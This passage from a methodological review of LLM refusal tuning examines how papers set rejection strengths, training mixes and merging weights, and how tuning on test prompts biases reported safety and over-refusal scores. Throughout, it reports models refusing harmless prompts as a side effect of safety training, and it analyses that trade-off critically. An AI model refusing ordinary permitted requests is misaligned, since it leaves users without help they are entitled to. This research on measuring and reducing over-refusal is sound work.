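| Vicuna-7B | 76% to 6% | 79.2% to 65.0% | 21.5% to 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% to 2% | 22.0% to 16.5% | 81.5% to 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% to 8% | 60.0% to 45.1% | 93.2% to 93.3% |

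Choosing α separately for each prompt did not remove the trade-off. All three models answered fewer of FalseReject's harmless prompts, although the researchers write that their method reduces unsafe answers without increasing false rejection. Qwen3 lost 15 points on FalseReject while its mathematics score stayed the same, so a developer who measured utility only with GSM8K would have missed the drop. The attack results move in steps of two points, which suggests that the test used 50 prompts. If so, Llama's improvement amounts to four prompts.

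The rule for when to intervene also affects rejection strength. With α fixed at 0.75 on Vicuna, raising the disagreement threshold for intervening from 0.5 to 1.0 increased PAIR's success rate from 2% to 8%. With a moving average in place of the running total, the same change increased it from 14% to 72%. The effect of a setting can thus depend heavily on the rest of the design. The comparison did not include harmless prompts, so it does not show whether using the running total also leads to more refusals of them.

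### One dial or several

Steering also acts at inference, along a refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven such directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

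Despite this, all eleven directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. With each one, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the researchers increased the steering coefficient. Both rates were approaching their maximum at the strengths reported in the main results, so the curve flattens there mainly because few prompts are left for the model to start refusing. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

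The researchers plotted these curves using 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, selected so that the original model refused exactly half of each group. This makes both increases and decreases in refusal easy to see, but an over-refusal rate that starts at 50% is a poor guide to ordinary use. Pooling the prompts could also hide differences between prompt types, like those between XSTest and OR-Bench in the earlier steering results.

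Removing a direction gave a less uniform result than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction based on safety refusals, the model almost stopped refusing both harmful and benign prompts, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Apparently, adding any one of the directions strongly enough can make a model refuse, while the refusals it gives without intervention depend on several directions.

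The size of the coefficient means little outside its own model. The researchers used 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, although the directions have the same length. Activations can differ in size between models and layers, so the same coefficient can have a small effect in one model and an overwhelming effect in another.

OPIUM, another method that acts at inference, reduced harmful compliance on Qwen2.5-7B from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with benign prompts also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The model lost about one point of full compliance for each point of safety gained. If anything short of full compliance counts as a refusal, the distance between harmful and benign prompts rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, so most of the change was a move along the trade-off curve. A comparison of only two settings cannot show whether a weaker intervention would have lost less benign compliance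 per point of safety.

### Changing the curve itself

In one of the experiments on political prompts, changing the training examples moved the curve much further. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 benign prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful prompt on the same subject. In one test pair, the benign prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. After four epochs, the model refused 4.2% of the benign prompts in 1,539 new pairs, down from 32.9%, and 87.7% of the harmful prompts, down from 91.9%. The estimated distance rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

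The improvement did not extend to all harmless prompts. In a similar comparison at epoch 12, refusals of the benign prompts in the pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. The training and test pairs were generated by the same procedure, so part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark.

Changing the reward is another option. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compare ordinary refusal training with what they call safe-completion training. Refusal training teaches the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, based on the request. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead, and the model should be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. The reward is

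helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer can earn some credit for helpfulness by explaining why the model cannot do what the user asked and suggesting a safe alternative.

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful applications, and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A short refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.2. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training favours it. Adding the scores would also rank the general explanation first. The larger change is that the reward gives credit for useful answers between refusal and full compliance. Multiplication matters most at the extremes, where a completely unsafe answer or a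 completely unhelpful refusal gets no reward, whatever its other score.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores implicitly sets a balance between them. Ranking answers by the product is the same as ranking them by log helpfulness + log safety, which gives the two terms equal weight. A developer could give safety more weight by squaring its score.

To isolate the effect of the training method, the OpenAI researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with each approach, and tested them on benign, dual-use and malicious requests. Safe-completion training made the model more helpful and improved safety, especially on dual-use requests. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. Improvement on both measures suggests a better trade-off curve, not just a change of threshold. But with only two models, the comparison does not show how sensitive either method is to the balance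 between the safety and helpfulness scores. An over-refusal rate would not distinguish partial answers from full ones.

The results for agents are less encouraging. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates an agent's tools. In this setting, safety means avoiding harmful actions while carrying out a task, and helpfulness means completing the task. The study used direct preference optimisation to train agents for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, or for one and then the other.

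Training for a single goal produced agents at the extremes. The effects of safety training largely lasted through later training for helpfulness, but all the trained agents still ended up close to one straight line on a plot of safety against helpfulness. Along a straight line, each equal gain in safety comes with the same loss of helpfulness, whereas in the threshold example the loss grows with each further gain. Changing the order of training moved agents along the line but did not take them clearly beyond it. Training for both goals at once had the same result, even though the training data contained examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful.

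## How papers and developers choose their settings

Developers must choose a training mix, loss weights and a rejection strength. Some run a sweep and keep the settings that give the best result. Others reuse a value from an earlier paper, or increase refusals as far as a cap on over-refusal allows. In each case, the published scores are easier to trust if the settings were chosen without using the test prompts.

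### The 108-configuration sweep

The number 108 in the earlier example comes from a sweep in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. Researchers at Beijing Normal University and Tencent built a training set called LIS, with 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 canary prompts. To find good settings for fine-tuning on 1,200 examples, they took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and trained it on 1,200 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, without any canary prompts. They tried six learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, one to three epochs, and six batch sizes from 1 to 32 examples on each of eight processors, for a total of 108 configurations.

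Together, these settings determine rejection strength, though none of them is a loss weight. An epoch takes 150 training steps with the smallest batch size and about five with the largest. With the AdamW optimiser, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far the weights can move. This product is about 4,500 times larger in the strongest configuration than in the gentlest.

The researchers measured unsafe responses on SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, two collections of harmful prompts that include jailbreaks. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but only for 60 of the 108 configurations, leaving out the two highest learning rates and one batch size. They compared these 60 by an F1 score that combines the share of harmful prompts answered safely with the share of harmless prompts not refused. The highest-scoring configuration used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶,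 two epochs and one example per processor.

The best-scoring learning rate and batch size are both the lowest in the grid, so an even lower learning rate might have done better. The researchers say the model performed consistently well across the 60 configurations. If the true differences between configurations were small, luck had a large influence on which one scored best.

The researchers used the settings chosen in the sweep to compare five ways of picking 1,200 harmful training prompts from a larger dataset. Four of the six scores come from SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, which were also used in the sweep. This overlap may make all the safety scores look slightly better, but it doesn't obviously favor any of the five methods, since they all used the same settings. The researchers' own method also did best on the two benchmarks not used in the sweep, with unsafe response rates of 0.55% on HarmEval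 and 16.8% on Jailbreak-Distillation, compared with 1.73% and 21.3% for random picking.

A more troubling reason they give for their settings is that the chosen configuration "clearly highlights the differences in the data". If they preferred settings that made the methods look different, the gaps may be larger than at other settings.

The paper's main comparison, between LIS and other training sets, includes all three sweep benchmarks, and five of its eleven scores come from them. However, the researchers tuned the settings for those models, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a total batch size of 32, on a separate validation set. This combination is one of the 108 in the sweep, so they had probably seen how it scored, though with other training data. The sweep could therefore have influenced the main results only indirectly.

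The researchers also used the settings they had tuned for LIS when training on every competing dataset. This could put a much larger set such as WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, at a disadvantage. Llama's F1 score was 79.4 when trained on all of WildJailbreak and 82.3 when trained on LIS. It was 71.5 when trained on 2,400 random WildJailbreak examples, to match LIS in size.

### A validation set from the same source as the training data

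To choose the ratio of harmful prompts to canary prompts in LIS, the researchers held out 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from training. They first trained on harmful prompts alone, and increasing the number from 600 to 1,800 lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 harmful prompts with five numbers of canary prompts. The table shows some of the results.

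| Harmful prompts | Canary prompts | Unsafe responses (of 2,000) | Harmless prompts refused (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% (17) | 12.0% (60) |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% (29) | 4.0% (20) |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% (22) | 1.4% (7) |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50% (30) | 1.0% (5) |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% (21) | 1.6% (8) |

Adding canary prompts clearly helps, but the best ratio is less certain. Of the 15 mixtures with canary prompts, none beats any of the last three in the table on both measures. The researchers chose 1,200 of each, which they describe as balanced and relatively small. The mixture of 1,000 and 1,400 has the same total size and the same sum of error rates, 2.5%, so the only basis for choosing between them is the preference for equal numbers. The two mixtures' over-refusal rates differ by two prompts out of 500, less than the standard error of either rate.

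The validation scores also predicted over-refusal on other prompts poorly. In the main comparison, a Llama model trained on LIS refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts across five public benchmarks, from 10.5% on FalseReject to 51.9% on EvoRefuse. A model trained on the same mixture had refused 1.4% of harmless prompts in the validation set. The training settings differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But by the earlier formula, picking the best of 15 mixtures on 500 prompts would explain only about one percentage point of the gap.

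The validation prompts were probably the main cause. The researchers had taken them from OR-Bench and rewritten them with the same multi-model procedure that produced the canary prompts for training. Testing on such prompts cannot show how the model will respond to harmless prompts that other people wrote.

### A ratio taken from another paper

Some researchers take their settings from earlier papers instead of searching for their own. In the fine-tuning experiments for FalseReject, Zhang and colleagues combined 12,000 general-purpose examples with 1,300 from their own dataset. They took this 90:10 ratio of utility data to safety data from *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, an earlier paper about a different method. They also followed earlier papers in training for three epochs with a batch size of 8.

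Borrowing a ratio from an earlier paper adds no new selection bias, because the later paper tests one configuration instead of picking the best of several. But results at one ratio cannot show whether 5% or 20% would have worked better. If the earlier paper tuned its ratio on popular benchmarks, the ratio may also be fitted to those benchmarks in later papers that run no sweep themselves.

A developer who borrows a ratio from a paper may also misunderstand which data it refers to. Zhang and colleagues use "safety data" to mean canary prompts, whose answers help with the harmless reading of a request and warn about the harmful one. A developer who took "10% safety data" to mean refusals of harmful prompts would build a very different training set.

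Training on FalseReject reduced over-refusal. Llama-3-8B gave at least partial help on 64.7% of prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench, up from 44.6%, and on 98.8% of FalseReject's own test prompts, up from 57.4%. The larger gain on FalseReject is not surprising, because the same procedure generated its training and test prompts.

OR-Bench is not fully independent of the training data either. FalseReject generated its prompts from eight existing datasets, including OR-Bench and the safety benchmark Sorry-Bench. One language model extracted people, places, objects and concepts from the datasets' prompts, and another model wrote new prompts from this material. The fine-tuning experiments also used OR-Bench and Sorry-Bench as test sets, so the training prompts may share subjects with the test prompts, even though their wording is new.

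Results on the other benchmarks suggest that this overlap has little effect on the safety findings. AdvBench was not among the eight sources. When Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on reasoning data, adding FalseReject raised the share of AdvBench prompts handled safely from 17% to 100%. On Sorry-Bench, the share rose from 33% to 98%. The over-refusal results have no similar check, because one of the two test sets was a source of the training data and the other came from the same generator as that data.

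### A separate strength for every table cell

A developer can also set a cap on over-refusal and look for the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts that the cap allows. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, use this rule to make models refuse one category of request, such as crime or legal advice. They first identify a small part of the network, less than 5% of the weights, that contributes most to refusals. They then fine-tune two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, changing only these weights. One copy learns to refuse and the other to comply. The edited model is

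original weights + α × (refusing copy − complying copy),

so α is the rejection strength.

The researchers computed the difference between the copies only once, so trying another α requires no new training. They searched for α between 0.1 and 3 separately for each of the 30 combinations of six models and five categories. Each time, they looked for a local maximum in refusals of harmful requests that kept refusals of benign requests below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal advice. Each cell of the results table therefore describes a different edited model, and no single model has all the published scores.

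The cap creates the kind of selection bias described earlier, with the roles of safety and over-refusal reversed. In the published table, three cells exceed the 10% cap that should apply to them, with benign refusal rates of 10.8%, 11.4% and 12.8%. A legal-advice cell exceeds the relaxed cap at 15.8%, although the highest rate given in the text is 12.8%.

These breaches are mildly reassuring, because no cell could exceed the cap if the researchers had applied it strictly to the same benign prompts that supplied the published scores. They either chose the settings using different prompts or applied the cap loosely. The rates move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 benign prompts and a standard error of about 1.3 points near the cap, so breaches of one or two points are unsurprising.

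They are less clear about how they tuned the methods they compare with their own. According to the experimental section, they tuned every method on held-out harmful prompts until the refusal rates were similar, then measured benign refusals without further tuning. This seems to conflict with a cap on benign refusals. If only their own method had a cap, the comparison would favour it.

The earlier threshold example gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The closest baseline edits the same type of weights but skips the step that selects the important ones. On crime prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline refused 86.0% of harmful and 15.4% of benign prompts, while the new method refused 83.6% and 2.6%. Lowering the baseline's strength until it also refused 83.6% of harmful prompts would reduce its benign refusals only to about 13%, so a cap cannot explain most of the difference in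 benign refusals.

The new method's advantage holds in only some categories. Its estimated distance between harmful and benign prompts is 2.9 on crime, compared with 2.1 for the baseline. Both score 1.4 on legal advice, and the baseline is ahead on sexual content, 2.1 to 1.8.

The stated rule does not fully explain the choices of α either. For sexual content on Gemma-3-4B, the main table shows the model refusing 74.2% of harmful prompts and 3.2% of benign ones. In a later experiment, Kasliwal and colleagues use a strength for the same model and category that gives refusal rates of 88.2% and 6.4%, and the benign rate is still below the cap. A search for the highest harmful refusal rate should have selected this second strength, but the search was for a local maximum and may have stopped before reaching it.

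That later experiment combined the edits for sexual content and health in one model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 88.2% to 82.2% on sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% on health, while refusals of benign requests fell from about 6% to 1.6%. Developers who combine edits may therefore need to search again for the right strengths.

### One score for several goals

A combined score removes the need for a cap, but its formula determines how much over-refusal matters. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) study model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models without further training. They merge eight versions of one base model: two each for following instructions, mathematics and coding, and one each for translation and safety. The merged model's weights are a weighted average of the eight versions' weights, so the coefficient on the safety version works similarly to the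 balance weight.

The researchers chose the coefficients to maximise the unweighted average of five benchmark scores, one for each skill. The safety score, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts from HarmBench, makes up a fifth of that average, and over-refusal is not included. To save computation, the researchers tested only the eight single models and the 28 equal-weight pairs. They then fitted a quadratic function to the 36 average scores and looked for the coefficients that maximise it.

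Jeong and colleagues state that the scores on these five benchmarks come from the same prompts they used to choose their settings. They also report results on five held-out sets, using WildGuardTest to measure safety. The held-out sets come mostly from other benchmarks, so these results can reveal overfitting to particular benchmarks as well as selection bias.

Small differences in the average benchmark score can determine how much safety training ends up in the model. On Gemma-2-9B, the best of the 36 tested combinations was a pair of instruction-following models with an average of 65.34. Pairing one of them with the safety model gave 65.19. When the researchers resampled the benchmark questions 1,000 times, the second pair won in 40.9% of the samples. Whether the chosen pair included the safety model depended partly on which questions were in the benchmarks. The fitted function gave a more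 stable choice, which combined all three models.

The researchers then checked whether ignoring over-refusal had distorted their ranking of 11 merging methods. They tested the finished models on 940 harmless prompts from WildGuardTest and replaced the safety score with the average of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts not refused. The table shows the held-out results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search, which both use earlier scores to decide what to test next, are averages of three runs.

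| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Average score | Average score with over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, 36 evaluations | 75.6% | 16.3% | 47.3 | 48.1 |
| Evolutionary search, 200 evaluations | 52.6% | 3.3% | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation, 36 evaluations | 48.4% | 5.0% | 42.8 | 47.5 |

When over-refusal was included in the score, SLIM fell from first place to second on Llama, where it refused more harmless prompts than any other method. It stayed in fourth place on Gemma, where it refused 5.6% of harmless prompts. Although its rank changed little, its lead over Bayesian optimisation on Llama shrank from 4.5 points to 0.6.

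Calculated as in the threshold example, the estimated distance between harmful and harmless prompts is 1.7 for SLIM, 1.6 for Bayesian optimisation and 1.9 for evolutionary search. Most of SLIM's lead in safety over Bayesian optimisation therefore came from refusing more readily, not from telling the prompts apart better. The comparison is rough because the Bayesian optimisation runs differed widely in how many harmful prompts the models refused.

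The test is also limited as a guide to tuning because it rescored models that the methods had already chosen using a target that ignored over-refusal. A target that included over-refusal might have led to different coefficients. A second test, which used only predictions from the fitted function, suggests that the coefficients can be sensitive to the target. On Llama, the safety model's coefficient fell from 0.30 to 0.13 when the researchers lowered the safety score's weight in the average from 1 to 0.75, and it reached zero at a weight of 0.5. On Gemma, it fell more gradually, from 0.26 to 0.16 at a weight of 0.5.

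The choice of benchmarks in a combined score can matter more than the weights. In its main comparison, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* calculates F1 using average over-refusal across five benchmarks, and LIS scores higher than the full WildJailbreak set. If the comparison had measured over-refusal only on XSTest, as the paper's earlier sweep did, WildJailbreak would have won on Llama, with an F1 of 91.4 to 77.5. The model trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the model trained on LIS refused 34.8%.

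### Ten works compared

The next table adds six works from earlier sections, chosen because they give some detail about their settings. It is not a systematic survey, so it cannot show how common each practice is. Researchers may also have used a split without reporting it.

| Work | Setting | How the researchers arrived at it | Relation to the reported prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, sweep | Learning rate, epochs, batch size | Best F1 score among 60 of 108 configurations | SALAD-Bench and S-Eval also supply later scores |
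| *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, data ratio | Harmful and canary prompts | Comparison of 15 mixtures | Separate validation set |
| Zhang and colleagues, FalseReject | Canary proportion of about 10% | Ratio borrowed from another paper | Both over-refusal tests are related to the training data |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Rejection strength α | Separate search for each model and category, with a cap | Held-out harmful prompts, unclear for benign ones |
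| Jeong and colleagues | Merging coefficients | Highest predicted average of five scores | Scores on the selection benchmarks and on held-out sets |
| Mazeika and colleagues, HarmBench | Three loss coefficients | All equal to one | Official validation and test behaviours |
| *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* | Canary proportion | Only zero and 50% tested | No search for the best proportion |
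| Menezes and colleagues, Manacá | Training mix | Trial and error on 50 probes | Larger final sets, which may include the probes |
| Peng and colleagues, MOSAIC | Weight on the KL term | Middle of a flat range in a sweep | Unclear whether the sweep used validation or test prompts |
| Goel and colleagues | Limits for two loss weights | Grid of nine combinations | HEx-PHI supplies the grid's scores and reported results |
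| Shen and colleagues | Mixing weight α | Two values picked after a sweep | FalseReject and GSM8K appear in both the sweep and the results |

These practices carry different risks. Mazeika and colleagues set all their loss coefficients to one, so they could not have picked values that scored well by luck. Goel and colleagues searched for settings on a benchmark that they also used to report results, so their choice could have benefited from luck. This overlap casts little doubt on their broad result, because attack success varied across the settings they tried by far more than chance could produce.

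Separate tuning prompts also vary in how well they protect against overfitting. HarmBench's validation behaviours come from the same benchmark as its test behaviours and include no harmless requests, so a developer who tuned on them alone could raise over-refusal without noticing. Jeong and colleagues come closest to fully separating tuning from testing, because they chose their settings using HarmBench and also tested on WildGuardTest. But their criterion for choosing settings did not include over-refusal, which they measured only after choosing them.

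Developers with their own commercial models also publish parts of their recipes. OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards gives the number of safety-related conversations, and its paper on safe completions gives the reward formula. These details help other developers repeat the training, but readers cannot tell from a number or formula alone whether the developer found it by searching over alternatives. They would also need to know which alternatives the developer tried, which prompts it used to compare them, and how much better the chosen one performed.

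## Experiments that compare tuned scores with held-out scores

When researchers tune their settings on test prompts, they can measure how much this improved the scores by also scoring the model on prompts that weren't used for tuning. Few refusal papers report these held-out scores, so some of the best measurements come from other areas of machine learning.

### A check with a fifth of the prompts

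Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair the loss of safety that fine-tuning on a harmless task can cause. They train a second copy of the model on safe answers to harmful prompts and blend some of its layers into the fine-tuned model. For each layer, they calculate a cosine similarity that falls as fine-tuning moves away from the direction of the original safety training. If it is below a threshold τ, they replace the layer's update with

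α × fine-tuned update + (1 − α) × safe update.

Raising τ brings in more safe layers, and lowering α gives those layers more weight. Both changes make the model safer but usually reduce its task performance, so τ and α together set the rejection strength.

The researchers measured unsafe answers on HEx-PHI and DirectHarm, two sets of harmful instructions, and tuned their settings on the same prompts. They write that tuning on the test set is "standard practice" because neither benchmark has a validation split, and every method they compare with theirs does the same.

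To check whether searching for settings on the full set had inflated their results, the researchers repeated the search for one model, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K math problems. They chose the settings on 20% of the data and tested the model on the other 80%. The search gave a τ of about 0.7, and the researchers describe the held-out safety and utility scores as statistically consistent with their main results. They conclude that searching on the full set does not lead to overfitting.

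That conclusion is stronger than the check supports. The paper gives no held-out scores and does not state which benchmark the researchers split. It describes 0.7 as identical to the default from the full-data experiments, but the best value for this model in those experiments was 0.75. This difference matters little if the scores barely change between the two values.

Tuned and held-out scores can also be "statistically consistent" even if tuning has inflated the tuned scores by a fair amount. This model's reported rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm is 8.8%. On a benchmark of 400 prompts, the held-out part would have 320, and the 95% margin of error on such a rate would be about three points. A held-out rate of almost 12% could therefore pass as consistent, though it would be about the same as the best competing method's 11.9%.

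Before this check, the researchers had trained the safe copy on four different amounts of data and kept the version that scored safest on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI. Unless they repeated that selection on the 20%, the held-out prompts had already influenced the result.

Tuning every method on the test prompts is not entirely fair either. SafeMERGE has several settings to search over, while its strongest competitor, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, had only four variants and so fewer chances to score well by luck. Even so, luck probably explains less than half of SafeMERGE's lead. Across four models and two tasks, its rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm averaged 3.1 points lower than this competitor's. By the earlier formula, picking the best of 20 equally good settings on 400 prompts would lower a 9% rate by about 1.3 points, assuming a correlation of 0.75. The true correlation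 may be lower, because the researchers sampled the models' answers at random.

Djuhera and colleagues also applied the method to three telecommunications tasks, apparently with the thresholds they had already chosen. Between 8.2% and 8.7% of Llama-3.1's answers on DirectHarm were unsafe, slightly less than for the first two tasks. The thresholds seem to work for new fine-tuning tasks. This does not show that they work for new harmful prompts, because the experiment used the same safety benchmarks.

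A random split of one benchmark can reveal selection bias but not overfitting to that benchmark as a whole. None of the experiments measured over-refusal. The merged Llama-3.1 gave fewer unsafe answers on DirectHarm than the original model did before fine-tuning (8.8% against 11.3%), possibly in part by refusing more harmless requests. The researchers recommend that future benchmarks include validation splits.

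### Thirty-six thousand classifiers

Fregonara and colleagues measured selection bias directly in a much larger experiment, though on classifiers and not on refusal. They used two image datasets, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each dataset, they tested eight model architectures with 30 runs each. In every run, they drew new training, validation and test sets, trained 30 randomly chosen configurations, and noted which scored best on the validation set and which on the test set. They trained 36,000 models in total.

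The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between the test scores of these two configurations. The validation and test sets were random samples of the same size, so configurations chosen on either set should be equally good on average. The average gain therefore measures selection bias.

| Dataset | Test examples | Average gain | Range across architectures | Predicted gain | Same configuration chosen |
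|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.2 points | 47.5% of runs |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.9 points | 19.2% of runs |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 points | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.4 points | 11.7% of runs |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 points | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.8 points | 40.4% of runs |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 points | 1.26 to 2.81 | 2.1 points | 24.6% of runs |

The predicted gains come from the earlier formula for the best of several equally good configurations, with 30 configurations and a correlation of 0.75. The measured gains are all somewhat smaller, as expected if some configurations really are better than others, because luck then has less effect on which one wins. Tuning on the test set gains nothing when the same configuration wins on both sets, which happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs but only about one in eight of the MRPC runs.

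The smaller language tasks are the better guide to refusal benchmarks, which are often even smaller. If 30 equally good configurations have a true over-refusal rate of 10% and are tested on 250 prompts, the same formula predicts a gain of 1.9 points. That is similar to the gain on RTE, but it would cut the reported over-refusal rate by almost a fifth.

Fregonara and colleagues consider the effect small because the average gain was less than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset. That comparison understates the problem, because selection bias always inflates the result and persists when the whole procedure is repeated, whereas random variation goes in both directions and shrinks when researchers average over more runs. A statistically significant advantage emerged after only about three configurations on four of the five datasets, and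 after about 13 on CIFAR-10.

Their stronger argument is that tuning on the test set barely changes the rankings. It raised every architecture's score by a similar amount, and the best architecture stayed in first place on every dataset. The whole ranking stayed the same on three datasets. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, with scores too close to distinguish. If readers only want to know which method is best, and all the methods had the same tuning, the bias largely cancels out.

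Score inflation from tuning on the test set does not cancel out when the methods being compared are tuned differently. On RTE, the language model RoBERTa scored 73.6% and DeBERTa 73.1% with both tuned on the validation set. DeBERTa scored 74.7% when tuned on the test set, so tuning only DeBERTa that way would have put it 1.1 points ahead of RoBERTa. A refusal paper that tunes its own method on the test prompts and runs the others with default settings creates the same advantage. Rankings are also of little use to a developer who wants to keep over-refusal below a fixed cap, because the cap applies to the rate itself.

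Based on these results, Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should openly report tuning on the test set. Textbooks treat the practice as a serious error, but several well-known image and language models are tuned this way in their published code. Disclosure would let readers check that competing methods were tuned the same way. It would be more useful if researchers also reported how many configurations they tried, because readers could then estimate the bias.

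The experiment probably understates the bias in some kinds of tuning. It used random search, in which no score influences the next try, and the researchers note that manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation could produce larger gains. Each measurement also covers a single search, whereas many research groups tune on the same public benchmark. A follow-up with 100 configurations and much larger datasets gave similar results, but it also used random search.

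The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images that other researchers collected to replicate the original. Configurations chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so the 0.12-point advantage from tuning on the test set had disappeared. Both groups scored nearly eight points lower than on the original images, so even a careful attempt to reproduce the dataset changed the scores far more than tuning on the test set had.

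### A test set that differs on purpose

The reassuring results depend on drawing the validation and test examples from the same pool. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images designed so that its test set differs from its training set. In ordinary datasets of this kind, a model can often guess the answer from the wording alone. For example, the answer to questions that begin with "Is there a" is usually "yes". VQA-CP rearranges the examples so that the common answers to each type of question in training are uncommon in the test set. A model that guesses from the wording should then do badly.

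VQA-CP has no official validation set, and in most papers that used it, researchers chose their settings on the test set. Teney and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the benchmark, which is to imitate a situation where nobody knows what the test data will look like. Each test score gives information about how the test answers differ from the training answers, and tuning builds that information into the model.

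They demonstrate the problem with a simple training penalty. They pair each question with an unrelated image and penalise the model for answering correctly, since without the right image it could only be guessing. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions held out from the training data and on the VQA-CP test set.

| Weight λ | Ordinary held-out questions | Test set, all questions | Test set, yes-or-no questions | Test set, open questions |
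|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% |

A researcher who tuned λ on the test set would choose 12 and report a gain of 16.6 points, enough to beat every published result in the comparison, but the same model is 10.5 points worse on ordinary questions. Nearly all of the gain comes from number questions and yes-or-no questions, where a model can succeed by avoiding the answer that was common in training. Picking yes-or-no answers at random, with the training frequencies inverted, gives 83.3% without using the image. On open questions, which are harder to guess, the model with λ = 12 is hardly better than the one with no penalty.

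Some of the improvement at λ = 5 may be real, because accuracy on open questions rose by two points. A researcher who looked only at the overall test score would have raised λ further. The usual check for side effects would also have missed most of the damage. Researchers commonly retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary accuracy, and on that dataset a weight of 12 lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

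Selection bias cannot explain a gain of 16.6 points. The λ of 12 is better for this test set and would also do better on a new sample of questions with the same inverted answers, so splitting the test set at random into a tuning half and a reporting half would not have exposed the problem.

### Which case refusal benchmarks resemble

Refusal benchmarks share features with both experiments. The prompts in a benchmark such as XSTest or DirectHarm all come from one procedure, so a random half resembles the other half. Tuning on all of them instead of half produces the kind of bias that Fregonara and colleagues measured, which is a few points at most for a typical search on a few hundred prompts. The bias could be larger with the 34 harmless probes used for Manacá.

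Refusal benchmarks are closer to VQA-CP in purpose. A developer measures harmful compliance to learn how the model will respond to attacks that nobody has written yet, and measures over-refusal to learn how it will treat real users. The test prompts also reverse a pattern in ordinary data, because alarming words often accompany harmful requests there but never do in a set of canary prompts. A model could get a perfect over-refusal score on such a set by answering everything that looks dangerous, just as it could do well on VQA-CP by avoiding the usual answer.

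Most developers also test on harmful prompts, which rules out the crudest version of this strategy, but subtler versions remain possible because the harmful and harmless prompts in a benchmark may differ in length, style or source. Training on the LIS dataset produced a low over-refusal rate on validation prompts but not on public benchmarks, which hints at this problem. More direct evidence requires a search that optimises scores on some safety benchmarks and then tests the best result on another.

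### Automated researchers and a hidden benchmark

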